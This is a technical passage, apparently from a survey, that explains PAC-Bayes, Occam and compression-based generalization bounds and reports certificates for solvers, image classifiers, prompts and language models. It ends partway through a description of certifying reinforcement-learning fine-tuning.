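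Nagarajan and Kolter had anticipated this defence and objected that a bound on the modified classifier does not fully explain why the original one generalizes. This is fair, but the defence does not need uniform convergence to explain everything, provided that some other argument covers the first part, R(ĥ) − R(Q). In the regression example, that argument uses the distribution of the features and a surrogate that nobody could build without knowing the noise, so it provides an explanation but not a certificate. To compute a certificate this way, a user needs a surrogate that can be constructed and a way to measure how far its risk is from that of ĥ. For classifiers, the difference in risk is at most the rate at which the two disagree, which the user can estimate from unlabelled inputs. Nagarajan's later thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, also uses unlabelled data to estimate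 the error empirically, without any measure of capacity.

### Worst-case and data-driven guarantees for solvers

Optimization algorithms have had worst-case guarantees for decades, so worst-case and computed bounds can be compared numerically. A quadcopter following a path, for example, repeatedly solves similar optimization problems with slightly different inputs. The solver repeats a simple step, and the designer wants to know how many steps will bring it close enough to the solution. Convergence theorems give a number of steps that is sufficient for every problem of a general type. Sambharya and Stellato (2024), in *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers*, instead ran the solver on a random sample of problems and counted how often it failed to reach the required tolerance in a given number of steps. The solver is fixed in advance, like the spam filter tested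 on held-out e-mails, so they applied the relative-entropy bound, with ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ).

The table gives the number of steps needed to reach a tolerance of 0.01. The figures in the last column hold for at least 99% of problems, with at least 99.19% confidence.

| Task | Worst-case limit | Enough for 99% of problems, as measured | Certified for 99%, from 1,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
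| Sharpening blurred images | 80,932 | 320 | 508 |
| Tracking a vehicle from noisy positions | 64 million | 150 | 162 |
| Quadcopter control | 83 million | 1,504 | 1,995 |

The certified numbers are between 8% and 59% above the measured ones, while the worst-case limits are too high by factors of hundreds to hundreds of thousands. These limits are also only estimates, because the convergence formula depends on the distance from the starting point to the solution, and Sambharya and Stellato took the largest distance in their data and added 10%. For the blurred images, they also assumed the fastest convergence rate that their sample allowed, which favours the worst-case limit in the comparison.

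The sample size determines which claims are possible. Each separate bound on a failure rate uses δ = 0.0001. After 100 problems without a failure, the upper bound is 9.4%, which supports a claim about 90% of cases but not about 99%. After 1,000 problems without a failure, the upper bound is 0.985%, which is just low enough to support a claim about 99%.

No finite number of test runs can bring this limit to zero. The worst-case guarantee does reach zero if the constants in the convergence theorem are correct, because after the stated number of steps the solver has met the tolerance on every problem the theorem covers, including problems from a different distribution. Sambharya and Stellato therefore use whichever of the two guarantees is stronger for a given number of steps.

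## Distance from a prior: PAC-Bayes bounds

The Occam bound does not work for predictors with real-valued parameters, because almost every such predictor gets a weight of zero. But a region of similar predictors can have a positive weight. If small changes to a digit classifier's parameters leave its answers unchanged, a bound can use the combined weight of all the settings that work equally well. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, are based on this idea.

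### From one predictor to a distribution

The user fixes a probability distribution P over predictors before seeing the data. The learner then returns another distribution, Q, instead of a single predictor. P is called the prior and Q the posterior, terms borrowed from Bayesian statistics. For each e-mail, the system draws a new filter at random from Q and uses its answer. The risk of this randomized predictor, R(Q), is the average of R(h) over filters h drawn from Q, and its empirical risk, R̂(Q), is the average of R̂(h).

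The measure of capacity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from P:

KL(Q‖P) = average, over h drawn from Q, of ln(Q(h)/P(h)).

The divergence is 0 when Q equals P and positive otherwise. The relative entropy between two coins is the special case with two outcomes. Divergence is measured here in nats, each about 1.44 bits. If Q is the prior restricted to a region with prior probability p, the ratio Q(h)/P(h) is 1/p everywhere in the region, so the divergence is ln(1/p). A divergence of 100 nats corresponds to a region with prior probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

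For neural networks, P and Q are usually Gaussian, with independent noise on each weight. If a weight has mean w₀ and variance λ under the prior, and mean w and variance s under the posterior, it contributes

½ · ((w − w₀)²/λ + s/λ − 1 + ln(λ/s))

to the divergence, and the contributions of all the weights add up. Moving the mean by one prior standard deviation adds half a nat, and narrowing the standard deviation to a tenth adds 1.8 nats. A weight that the network does not need can keep its prior distribution and adds nothing. A network with a million weights can therefore have a small divergence if only a few of them need precise values.

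The prior does not have to be true. As with the weights in the Occam bound, a poor choice loosens the bound but does not make it false. The posterior can also be any distribution and need not come from Bayes' rule. Langford puts "prior" in quotation marks for this reason.

### The proof

For a given sample, let f(h) = n·KL(R̂(h)‖R(h)), which is large when the sample is misleading about h. The proof has to limit the average of f under whatever Q the learner returns. Its first step, the change of measure, replaces this with an average under the prior. For every Q,

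average of f under Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(average of e^f under P).

To see why, multiply the prior probability of each h by e^f(h), rescale so that the total is 1, and call the result P*. The divergence KL(Q‖P*) equals the right-hand side of the inequality minus the left-hand side, and a divergence is never negative. As Balsubramani points out, keeping this divergence would turn the inequality into an equality.

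The inequality holds for every sample and every Q at once. The sample matters only through one number, the average of e^f under the prior, so the proof needs no union bound over posteriors.

The second step bounds the mean of that number over samples. For one predictor with risk p, the Chernoff bound shows that the probability of exactly k mistakes in n examples is at most e^(−n·KL(k/n‖p)). The mean of e^f is the sum, over k from 0 to n, of this probability times e^(n·KL(k/n‖p)). Each term is at most 1, so the mean is at most n + 1. In 2004, Andreas Maurer reduced this to 2√n, which is 200 instead of 10,001 for the running example. The bound holds for each predictor, so it also holds for an average over predictors drawn from P. P must be fixed before the data are seen, because a prior that depended on the sample could put more weight on the predictors for which the sample is misleading.

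The third step is Markov's inequality, by which the average of e^f under the prior exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ. Finally, relative entropy is convex, so KL(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) is at most the average of KL(R̂(h)‖R(h)) under Q. Putting the steps together, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every posterior Q,

KL(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ K, where K = (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n.

If Q puts all its probability on one predictor h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)). The theorem then becomes the relative-entropy version of the Occam bound with an extra ln(2√n) term, which is 5.3 nats for 10,000 examples.

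### What a divergence of 100 nats does to the bound

As with a single fixed filter, there are two ways to turn the inequality into an error rate. Replacing relative entropy with 2(p − q)² gives the square-root form,

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √(K/2).

Inversion, the tighter method, uses a computer to find the largest R(Q) that satisfies the original inequality. Suppose the filters drawn from Q average 200 mistakes on 10,000 training e-mails, the divergence is 100 nats and δ is 0.05. Then ln(2√n/δ) is 8.3, so K is 108.3/10,000, or 0.0108. The square-root method bounds R(Q) by 9.4%, and inversion bounds it by 4.8%. Other divergences give the following certificates.

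| KL(Q‖P) in nats | Square-root form | Inversion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 9.4% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 24.5% | 15.2% |
| 5,000 | 52.0% | 44.8% |

Inversion helps so much here because the filters make few mistakes. If they made none, inversion would give a bound of 1 − e^(−K), which is about K, or 1.1% for 100 nats, while the square root would still add 7.4 percentage points. At a 38% error rate, the two methods agree to within about a tenth of a point, because the square root assumes a variance that is then nearly correct.

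Langford shows how a linear classifier can have a small divergence despite its many weights. The prior draws each weight from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The posterior is the same Gaussian shifted by a distance μ in the direction of the learned weights. The other directions are unchanged, so the divergence is μ²/2 regardless of the number of pixels, and a divergence of 100 nats gives a μ of about 14. The randomized classifier makes few mistakes if most images lie well away from the boundary, as measured by the cosine of the angle between the image and the weight vector, counted as positive when the label is correct. With μ = 14, the classifier mislabels an image with a cosine of 0.1 about 8% of the time and an image with a cosine of 0.2 about 0.2% of the time. If its average error over 10,000 training images is 2%, the certificate is 4.8%. The best VC certificate for linear classifiers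 of fours and nines with the same error count was 43%, but it covers a single classifier without noise.

Inversion has no simple formula, which is inconvenient for training by gradient descent, so researchers have looked for explicit formulas that closely approximate it. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, prove that R̂(Q) + K + √(2R̂(Q)K) is a valid bound. It gives 5.2% in the running example, compared with 6.2% for an earlier formula by Tolstikhin and Seldin, whose middle term is 2K instead of K. They also derive the gradient of the inverted bound itself, so a program can minimize that bound directly.

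### Training a network on its own bound

Since the theorem holds for every Q at once, a learner can search for the Q with the smallest bound. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) did this for networks with far more weights than training examples in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. They suspected that ordinary training finds solutions surrounded by a large volume of others that are nearly as good. If so, a broad posterior could have low training error while staying close to the prior.

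Dziugaite and Roy first trained each network in the ordinary way and centred the posterior on the resulting weights, with a separate variance for each weight. They centred the prior on the weights' random initial values, with one variance λ for all of them. Those values don't depend on the data, so the prior is legitimate. The divergence then depends on how far each weight has moved from its initial value. They could also choose λ from a grid after seeing the data, because they divided δ among the grid values.

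At each step, the program adds fresh Gaussian noise to the weights and measures the loss of the noisy network. It then adjusts the means and variances to reduce the sum of this loss and the square-root allowance. The error rate does not change smoothly with the weights, so the program uses a smooth loss that is never smaller than the zero-one loss.

Computing the certificate then requires the average training error over all possible noise, which nobody can calculate exactly. Dziugaite and Roy estimated it by Monte Carlo, sampling 150,000 noisy networks. They used a relative-entropy bound, with its own failure probability of 0.01, to account for the sampling error, which was at most about 0.2 percentage points. Combined with δ = 0.025 for the data, this means the certificates hold with probability at least 96.5%.

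The task was to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using 55,000 training images. For six networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million weights, the certified upper bounds on error were between 16.1% and 22.3%. The randomized networks misclassified 3.2% to 3.5% of the test images, and the original networks misclassified 1.3% to 1.8%. The tightest known upper bounds on the networks' VC dimensions ranged from 26 million to 187 million.

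The divergence also differs between real and random labels, as Zhang and colleagues' experiment showed it must for a bound to be useful. For a network with one layer of 600 hidden units, it was 5,144 nats with real labels and 201,131 with random ones. The certificate for random labels was vacuous, as it should be, since the network's test error was 50%. Network size affected the divergence much less. The largest network had five times as many weights as this one, but its divergence was only 1.7 times as large.

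These certificates showed that the training images alone contain evidence that such networks generalize. They were a poor substitute for a test set, however, because they were about five to six times the test error, while a held-out bound from the 10,000 test images was about half a percentage point above it.

Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, trained networks to recognize all ten digits, using an objective that is tighter at low error rates. With the prior again centred on random starting values, a fully connected network (one in which each unit receives input from the whole previous layer) had a certificate of 31.6% and a test error of 9.2%. A convolutional network, which is better suited to images, had a certificate of 21.7% and a test error of 5.1%. When they gave the divergence almost no weight during training, the convolutional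 network's test error fell to 3.1%, but its certificate rose to 28.2%. Users of this method therefore have to give up some accuracy to get a better guarantee.

Progress with such priors has been slow. On MNIST, García-Pérez and colleagues reduced the certificate of a fully connected network from 42.5% to 33.5% by changing the formula used in training. Targeting the error rate directly and adjusting the weight on the divergence lowered it to 31.5%, almost exactly what Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had reported for a network of the same design. On CIFAR10, where guessing gives a 90% error rate, they obtained 73.8% for a network of about 10,000 weights, and models larger than those in their tables gave vacuous bounds. They attribute this to the divergence, which grows with the number of weights even when the network effectively uses far fewer dimensions.

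*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports the same problem, with conventional PAC-Bayes bounds on MNIST rising from 45.2% for a linear classifier with 7,850 parameters to more than 100% for networks with at least 100,000. Dziugaite and Roy obtained non-vacuous bounds for even larger networks, so the number of parameters is not decisive by itself, and how carefully the posterior is fitted to the bound probably matters too. The 2026 paper proposes placing the prior and posterior over possible data sources instead of over weights, which removes the parameter count from the formula.

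### Priors learned from part of the data

The prior must be independent of the examples used to compute the certificate, but it may depend on other examples. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues therefore split the training data. They trained a network on the first part in the ordinary way and centred the prior on its weights. They then trained the posterior on all the data, starting from the prior, and computed the certificate from the second part only.

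This lowered the certificates substantially, from 31.6% to 2.8% for the fully connected network on MNIST. Dziugaite and Roy had tried another kind of learned prior on the same design in 2018, and their best certificate was 21%, for a network with a test error of 12%. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues call their approach self-certified learning, because it trains on every example and needs no separate test set to produce a guarantee.

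However, the second part of the data may just be acting as a held-out set for a network trained on the first part. García-Pérez and colleagues raise this objection and leave learned priors out of their study. They argue that on CIFAR10 the posterior barely moves from the prior and is no more accurate, so the method amounts to a more complicated version of an ordinary split into training and test data.

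The last column of the table below is a check calculated from the published figures. It gives the exact binomial bound that the prior network would get if the second part of the data were used as a plain held-out set. The calculation uses the same total failure probability, 3.5%, and assumes that the prior network's error rate on those images equals its test error.

| Network, data and share used for the prior | Test error, prior network | Test error, randomized network | PAC-Bayes certificate | Held-out bound, prior network |
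|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST, 50% | 2.02% | 2.02% | 2.79% | 2.17% |
| Convolutional, MNIST, 50% | 1.04% | 1.04% | 1.55% | 1.15% |
| 15 layers, CIFAR10, 70% | 14.90% | 14.75% | 16.67% | 15.44% |
| 9 layers, CIFAR10, 50% | 25.18% | 23.07% | 37.30% | 25.68% |

In the first two rows, the second stage of training did not improve the test error. The convolutional network's divergence was about 3 nats, less than the 9.5 nats from the term ln(2√n/δ). Its certificate is in effect a held-out bound on a noisy copy of the prior network, and testing the prior network directly would have given a lower figure.

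The posterior in the last row did learn from the second part of the data. Its test error is two points lower than the prior's, but its divergence from the prior is about 1,500 nats and its certificate is 12 points above the held-out bound. When the same network was trained with another objective, the posterior stayed close to the prior and the certificate was 29.0%, but accuracy did not improve. Nearly all of the tightness in these experiments therefore comes from the data split. The objection does not apply to certificates with random priors, which use all the examples for both training and certification.

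Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also used the certificates to choose training settings, which would otherwise require a validation set. In more than 600 runs on a tenth of MNIST, networks with lower certificates tended to have lower test errors. Choosing the best of many certificates requires a union bound, but even 42 million combinations of settings would add only about 0.0006 to K. The same correction works for a held-out bound, so being able to search over settings is not a reason to prefer PAC-Bayes when a held-out set is available.

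### A language model as the prior

A prior can be informative without using any examples from the task. In prompt optimization, a program searches for the instruction that makes a language model perform best on a set of labelled examples. The model's weights stay fixed, so the predictors are the possible prompts. A language model assigns a probability to every text, which can serve as the prior. If the posterior puts all its probability on one prompt, the divergence is −ln P(prompt), which is small for a short, natural instruction. Akinwande and colleagues obtained tight bounds this way in 2023, but they used thousands of examples.

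Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, applied the method to detecting hate speech in online comments with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, using between 150 and 300 examples. They sharpened the prior by conditioning the language model on a short description of the task before it assigned probabilities to the prompts. The search, which minimized the bound, selected the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had a divergence of 17.4 nats, a training error of 13.1% and a test error of 11.2%. The bound was 46.8% at 90% confidence.

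Without the task description, the best prompt had a divergence of 44.5 nats and a bound of 73%, recalculated for the same 160 examples. A search for accuracy alone produced a long instruction that listed protected characteristics. Its training error was lower, at 8.7%, but its divergence was 83.3 nats and its bound for 160 examples was 95%. Its test error was 14.1%, which suggests some overfitting, although the 95% intervals for all the test errors overlap.

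With so few examples, the bound depends heavily on the formula. The paper gives the Tolstikhin–Seldin formula, which would yield 61% for the winning prompt. The reported 46.8% matches the sharper formula that García-Pérez and colleagues prove. Inversion would give 37%. If the prompt had been chosen in advance, the same 21 mistakes in 160 examples would give an exact binomial bound of about 17%.

These figures all assume a fixed n, but the search tested promising prompts on more examples than others, so n depended on the results. Madras and colleagues also tried a prior built from prompts found in an earlier run on the same task. Such a prior is valid only if the earlier run used different examples.

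### From a randomized predictor to a single one

Unlike the prompt bound, which covers one particular prompt, the certificates for neural networks cover a randomized network that draws new noise for every prediction. In practice, people use a network with fixed weights, usually the mean of the posterior. In Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' experiments, the mean often predicted better than the randomized network. For the fully connected network with a random prior, its test error was 5.6%, compared with 9.2% for the randomized network. The theorem does not guarantee this improvement, and the mean could in principle do much worse than the networks sampled around it.

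The average risk R(Q) alone is enough to bound the risk of some fixed predictors. In a two-class problem, a majority vote over all the filters in Q is wrong only when at least half of them, weighted by Q, are wrong. Its risk is therefore at most 2R(Q), so the running example's 4.8% becomes 9.6%. Langford notes that one can also reduce the noise until the randomized classifier almost never disagrees with the fixed one. For a linear classifier, this requires a larger μ, which increases the divergence.

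A different version of the theorem covers a single draw from the posterior. Ghoddousi Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, use it for robot controllers, because an engineer will install one controller and cannot average the actions of all possible ones. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a constant a fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

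R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + (ln(Q(h)/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/a + a/(8n).

For a single drawn predictor, the bound replaces the divergence with the quantity it averages, the logarithm of the ratio of posterior to prior density, evaluated at that predictor. If this logarithm is 100 nats for a drawn spam filter with 2% training error, the best choice of a gives an error bound of 9.2%. The probability is now over both the sample and the draw, so an engineer who draws ten controllers and installs the one that looks best can no longer rely on this bound at the stated confidence.

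When the predictors form a list, the posterior can put all its probability on one of them, as in the prompt example. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) does this for language models that assess the safety of other models' output. It compares several PAC-Bayes formulas on the same judges and finds a generalized form of Catoni's bound tightest. For a network with real-valued weights, this kind of posterior has an infinite divergence unless the weights are first rounded or compressed. Bazinet and colleagues instead certify a simpler predictor and use unlabelled inputs to estimate how often it disagrees with the unmodified network.

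## Description length: compressing the model or the sample

The Occam bound can cover a neural network that has been rounded or compressed into a file. If we fix a code for predictors before seeing the data, we can give each predictor h the weight P(h) = 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its file in bits. The capacity term in the bound then depends only on ℓ.

### From bits to percentage points

The weights have to add up to at most 1, and they do if no file in the code is the beginning of another. If you flip a fair coin and write down ones and zeros until they form a complete file, a particular file of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ). At most one file can come up, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. Ordinary computer files lack this property, but a header that gives the length of the file restores it. For a file of 1,000 bits, the header adds about 20 bits.

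Since ln(1/P(h)) equals ℓ ln 2, the Occam bound takes the following form. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every predictor in the code,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((ℓ ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/2n).

Suppose the spam filter that made 200 mistakes on 10,000 training e-mails can be described in 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. Then ℓ ln 2 is 693, the margin is about 19 percentage points and the certificate is 20.7%. Inverting the relative entropy instead of using the square root lowers the certificate to 12.0%.

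A code can describe a predictor without listing its parameters. In the prompt experiments, the language model that assigned probabilities to prompts was in effect a code, in which "Is this hate speech?" took 25 bits. Langford describes a classifier by the choices the learning algorithm made to reach it, such as "second choice, third choice, first choice". The bounds he computed this way were never vacuous on 13 standard data sets. They were better on some of the smaller sets than a held-out bound that required setting aside a fifth of the data.

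### How many bits a data set can pay for

The margin depends almost entirely on the ratio of ℓ to n. A margin of 10 percentage points allows one bit of description for about every 35 examples. Ten thousand examples allow 284 bits, a million allow 3.6 kilobytes, and a billion allow 3.6 megabytes. Larger data sets therefore make it possible to certify larger models, provided that the model grows no faster than the data.

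For a predictor that makes no training errors, the relative-entropy form becomes especially simple. If we ignore the small term for δ, it is

R(h) ≤ 1 − 2^(−ℓ/n).

With two classes, this bound reaches 50% and becomes vacuous when ℓ equals n, the number of bits needed to list the n training labels. With more classes, the threshold is again the length of the list of labels. The bound is therefore informative only if the file is shorter than a plain list of the labels it reproduces. No code fixed in advance can shorten more than a tiny fraction of all possible lists of labels, so a network that has memorized random labels will almost certainly get a vacuous bound.

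MNIST has 60,000 training images of ten digits, and their labels take up about 25 kilobytes. Researchers have certified a version of LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, with 431,000 parameters. At 32 bits each, the parameters take up 1.7 megabytes, about 70 times as much as the labels, so storing the network this way does not compress them.

### Compressing image classifiers

Engineers had already developed ways to shrink networks to fit on phones. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) used these methods to derive error bounds. They set all but 1.5% of LeNet-5's parameters to zero and rounded the rest to 16 shared values. The resulting 8.1-kilobyte file contained only the shared values and, for each remaining parameter, its position and a four-bit code.

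The network also tolerated small amounts of noise in its parameters, so the file stored them more precisely than necessary. Zhou and colleagues used a PAC-Bayes bound to discount the unneeded bits. Their posterior adds Gaussian noise to each nonzero parameter, and their prior gives more weight to networks close to those that short files can encode. This reduced the effective size to 6.2 kilobytes and gave an error bound of 46% with 95% confidence.

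Zhou and colleagues did the same for ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. They compressed MobileNet, a network designed for phones, to an effective size of 350 kilobytes, and it still classified 65% of the training images correctly. The upper bound on its error was 96.5%, compared with an error of 99.9% for random guessing. This was the first non-vacuous bound for ImageNet, and it depended on a formula close to inversion, because the square-root form would have given a bound above 120%. Zhou and colleagues call their bounds "far from tight" and estimate that an effective size of about 30 kilobytes would make the ImageNet bound sharp.

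They also proved a converse, that a learner whose predictors do much better on training examples than on new ones must, on average, produce predictors with long descriptions, because the predictors have to store information about which examples they were trained on. An experiment on CIFAR10 with partly random labels gave a less clear-cut result. Networks lost almost no training accuracy when half of their parameters were removed, even if every label was random. The networks trained on random labels deteriorated faster only with heavier pruning.

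Pruning starts with a large network and cuts it down. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, instead trained networks that were small to describe from the beginning. Their parameters are

θ = θ₀ + Pw,

where θ₀ is a random starting point, w is a short list of numbers and P is a random matrix that spreads w over all the parameters. A computer can regenerate θ₀ and P from a seed fixed in advance, so they cost nothing in the bound. Training changes only w. The method then rounds w to a few levels, which it also learns, and gives the common levels shorter codes.

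This reduced the LeNet-5 file from 6.2 to 0.38 kilobytes and the MNIST certificate from 46% to 11.6%. On ImageNet, a file of 46 kilobytes gave a certificate of about 94%. A longer w fits the training data better but takes more bits to describe, so Lotfi and colleagues tried several lengths and kept the best bound. On ImageNet, this compromise left a high training error. The file size and certificate imply that the compressed network misclassified around 70% of its training images.

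On CIFAR10 the certificate was 58.2% from a random starting point and 35.1% when θ₀ came from a network trained on ImageNet. With the ImageNet start, the file has to describe only the changes from the earlier network, which are small if the two tasks have much in common. Learning θ₀ from part of the CIFAR10 data lowered the certificate to 16.6%, but left almost nothing for the file to describe. The result was essentially a held-out bound, which supports the objection to learned priors in the previous section.

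Because the file size adapts to the task, it can also show what makes a task learnable. On CIFAR10, convolutional networks, which exploit the arrangement of neighbouring pixels, had shorter descriptions than fully connected networks with the same number of parameters. Shuffling the pixels removed this advantage. With shuffled labels, every bound was 100%. Training on the whole data set at every step, instead of on small random batches, barely changed the bounds. They went from 11.6% to 11.2% on MNIST, and from 74.7% to 75.3% on CIFAR10 with the network used in that comparison. This is evidence against the common idea that networks generalize because of the randomness of ordinary training.

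These certificates cover only the compressed networks, with noise added in Zhou and colleagues' case, and not the original networks, which may well be more accurate.

### Language models, with documents as examples

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Its usual loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A certificate for this loss is hard to obtain because neighbouring tokens are not independent, the loss has no upper limit, and the models are enormous.

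*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) deals with the first problem by treating each document as one example. The loss on a document is the average loss over its tokens, and the theorem requires only the documents to be independent of each other.

Mixing the model's predictions with random guessing limits the loss. If the model gives a token probability p and the vocabulary has V tokens, the smoothed model gives it (1 − α)p + α/V. With α = 0.1 and a vocabulary of about 50,000, every token gets a probability of at least two in a million, so no loss exceeds 19 bits. A larger α narrows the range of the loss but makes the predictions worse. The user may choose α after training, because α is part of the model's description.

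For the third problem, they extended the random-subspace method by combining it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which represents the change to a large parameter matrix as the product of two thin matrices. Their version, SubLoRA, generates the entries of the thin matrices from an even shorter list of numbers. They used it to train GPT-2 models from scratch on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with more than 9 billion tokens.

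Computing the training loss on every document would have taken three days on eight graphics processors. A second bound uses a random sample of 10,000 documents instead, which took 45 minutes to evaluate on one processor. Sampling adds a Hoeffding term of about 1.2% of the range of the loss, or roughly a quarter of a bit.

The table shows the results for the smallest model, which has 124 million parameters. The original model, in the third column, has the same design but was trained in the ordinary way.

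| | SubLoRA model | Original model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on loss, bits per token | 12.12 | 70.76 | 15.62 |
| Measured loss on other documents, bits per token | 10.53 | 4.35 | 15.62 |
| Upper bound on error of the top guess | 96.4% | 100% | 99.99% |
| Upper bound on error of the top 100 guesses | 58.3% | 100% | 99.8% |

The certified model is much worse than the uncertified one and often writes ungrammatical text. Still, its loss bound of 12.12 bits proves that it learned something about web pages in general and did not just memorize the ones it saw. Strictly, this proves generalization only for the compressed models, although Lotfi and colleagues present it as proof that large language models generalize.

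They also conclude that larger models have better bounds, but the evidence is thin. Four larger models, with up to 849 million parameters, had loss bounds between 11.95 and 12.10 bits, slightly better than the smallest model's 12.12. Their bounds on the error of the top 100 guesses were all slightly worse, and their bounds for the top guess were better in some cases and worse in others. The team tuned the smallest model far more thoroughly, so the larger ones could perhaps do better than they did in this comparison.

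When the team shuffled the tokens during training, all the bounds got worse. The bound for the top guess became vacuous, but the loss and top-100 bounds stayed below the level of random guessing. A model that has learned only which words tend to occur together can evidently still produce a useful shortlist of guesses.

### Counting tokens instead of documents

A document may contain thousands of tokens, so counting documents ignores most of the evidence. Tokens are not independent, but a weaker property is enough. For each position in the training text, take the expected loss if the next token were drawn again after the same preceding text, and subtract the loss on the token that appeared. For any model fixed in advance, this difference has mean zero given the preceding text. The running total of these differences is therefore a martingale. Azuma's inequality bounds how far it gets from zero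 with high probability, much as Hoeffding's does for independent losses.

A later paper by Lotfi's group used Azuma's inequality to obtain bounds that count tokens. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened them with an inequality that takes account of how much the loss actually varies. They measure loss in nats. If a model has N parameters, each rounded to b bits, and trains on D tokens, the description length per token is approximately

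C = (N/D) · b ln 2.

The bound on the expected loss per token is then

training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + rounding loss.

Here Σ measures the variation in the loss, √(2C) is the term added by smoothing, and the rounding loss is the increase in training loss from using b bits instead of full precision. The leading term has C where the Azuma version has √C, which is an improvement because C is well below 1.

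The bound now depends mainly on the number of parameters per token. For a fixed computing budget, the best results come from about 20 training tokens per parameter, a rule researchers established with a model called Chinchilla. At three bits per parameter, such a model needs only 0.15 bits of description per training token. Finzi and colleagues round C to 1/9 and give typical values of 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats for the four additions, which total 1.8 nats. With a training loss of about 2 nats, the certificate is 3.8 nats, while random guessing has a loss of about 11. A model that always gave equal probability to 45 tokens, one of them correct, would have a loss of 3.8 nats. With Azuma's inequality, the leading term alone would be about 2.6 nats instead of 1.2.

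The team evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models whose training text and intermediate versions are public. They rounded the parameters to four bits and used δ = 0.01. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because rounding degraded it too much. For the others, the certificate improved with model size. But most of the gap between training loss and certificate came from C ln V and the smoothing term, which stay constant if both the bits per parameter and the tokens per parameter are fixed. The gap shrank only because the loss varied less and rounding increased it less.

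Finzi and colleagues argue that C itself should fall with size by estimating how much information a model absorbs in training. Suppose a sender transmits the training text one token at a time, and both sender and receiver train identical copies of the model as they go. Each token takes as many bits as the current model's loss on it. At the end, the receiver has both the text and the trained model. Subtracting the bits needed to send the text using the finished model leaves an estimate of the information in the model, which is the area between the training curve and its final level.

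For Pythia, this estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, so C would fall as models grow. At the sizes tested, it gave looser bounds than counting parameters, but the trend suggests that it would start to give tighter ones at 20 to 30 billion parameters. The subtraction relies on an estimate that is not a strict lower limit, so the resulting figures support an explanation of why large models generalize but are not fully valid guarantees.

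The certificate that comes from a real file covers the rounded and smoothed model. Four-bit models are in everyday use, so this model is far closer to a practical one than SubLoRA's. However, the guarantee is narrower, because it concerns new draws of single tokens after passages from the training text, while a user wants to know about new passages. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the step from new tokens to new passages still needs an explanation.

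### Certifying what fine-tuning changed

A description is much shorter if it covers only the changes to a model that already exists. Zhu, Alur and Kang used this to certify language models with 4 billion parameters in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a program checks them, and training makes the correct answers more likely. The base model, the open-weight Qwen3.5-4B, has the same role as Lotfi's random starting point and adds no bits to the description.

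The Occam bound concerns predictors that give a definite result on each example drawn from a fixed distribution. It is difficult to apply to these models because they generate their answers at random. The same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, and the distribution of its answers depends on its parameters.

Zhu and colleagues solve this with the Gumbel-max trick, which moves all the randomness into noise that does not depend on the model. For each possible token, the computer draws a number U uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and adds −ln(−ln U) to the logarithm of the token's probability. It then picks the token with the highest total. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, and the draws are 0.5 and 0.9, the totals are 0.01 for "yes" and 1.05 for "no", so the model writes "no". Over random draws, the probability of "yes" is still exactly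 0.7. Once the noise for a whole answer is fixed, the answer is a deterministic function of the prompt, the noise and the model, so a prompt and its noise together form an ordinary example.

Let A(h) be the accuracy of model h on new prompts and Â(h) its accuracy on n training prompts, with s answers to each. If the change to the base model takes ℓ bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every such h,

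A(h) ≥ Â(h) − (1 + 1/√s) · √((ℓ ln 2 + 2 ln ℓ + ln(2/δ))/2n).

With 456,285 prompts, 64 answers per prompt, a change of 6,000 bits and δ = 0.05, the three terms in the numerator are 4,159, 17 and 4, so the square root is 6.8 points. The factor of 1.125 in front raises the penalty to about 7.6 points. This factor arises because the proof bounds the randomness of the prompts and of the answers separately. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the average score on each prompt would avoid the factor and give a penalty of 6.8 points, since these averages are independent and lie between 0 and 1.

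A change of 6,000 bits is tiny for a model with 4 billion parameters, and Zhu and colleagues reach this size in three stages.

1. They train a teacher by reinforcement learning, with an ordinary LoRA adapter, which is an add-on that modifies the base model. The teacher can be as large as they like, because the bound depends only on the final model and not on how they found it.

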